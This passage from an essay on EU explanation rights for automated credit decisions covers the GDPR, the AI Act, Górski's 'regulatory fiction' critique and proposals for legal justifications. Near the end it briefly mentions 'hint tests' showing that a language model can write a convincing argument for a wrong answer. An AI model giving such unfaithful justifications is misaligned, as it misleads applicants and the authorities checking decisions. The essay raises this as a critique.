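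A company that can't explain even this much can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make a genuine decision with the model's help. This option isn't available to consumer lenders in the EU because the Consumer Credit Directive also covers partly automated assessments. Article 86 of the AI Act should limit the option for employers once its effect is clear.

### Explanations that satisfy the law without helping anyone

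Because the laws require an account of a decision and tools can generate one for almost any model, a company may comply on paper while the applicant learns nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". Górski argues that explanation tools provide information developers want, such as which inputs have large weights, whereas a refused applicant needs to know what to do next. The evidence includes studies by Górski and colleagues in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The tools highlighted the passages of text that mattered most to a classification, but lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument. These studies support the claim that the tools' raw output is hard for outsiders to use, but they did not include loan applicants or test simple sentences about what would have changed a decision.

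An explanation that people can read may still not satisfy the law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined what several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors, would require of an explanation. They concluded that each area needs different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them, especially because the methods are not faithful enough and do not indicate how certain their explanations are. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) sorts the Act's explanation duties by features such as who receives the explanation and what it covers, then ranks tools by how well their properties match those duties. The ranking can help a developer choose a tool, but someone still has to test whether the tool describes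 the developer's model correctly.

Górski's remedy is to interpret the right to explanation as a right to a justification, meaning the reasons that support the decision. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't justify a ruling by saying only that the expert decided the case. A bank that refuses credit in reliance on a credit agency should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Górski draws on official European guidelines, which list the information to provide: the categories of data, why they are relevant, how the organisation built the profile, and how it used the profile in the decision.

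This would give applicants far more to argue with than a list of weights would. For example, Taylor's refused applicant wanted to know the bank's reasons for treating short credit histories as risky, and Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people such reasons.

A persuasive justification may have little to do with how the model reached its output. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the results of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to limit false statements. But a language model can write a good argument for a wrong answer, as the hint tests showed, and an applicant would find it hard to tell that argument from a true account. A justification would also not meet the standard of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment unless it described the procedure the company actually applied.

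The agency told CK that it had weighted her data equally. That sounded fair and could have been made into a respectable justification, but it did not explain how someone with a very good score could be too great a risk for €10 a month. To find that out, an applicant like CK needs the profile the operator received, a truthful account of how the agency produced it, and an authority with the power to check both.
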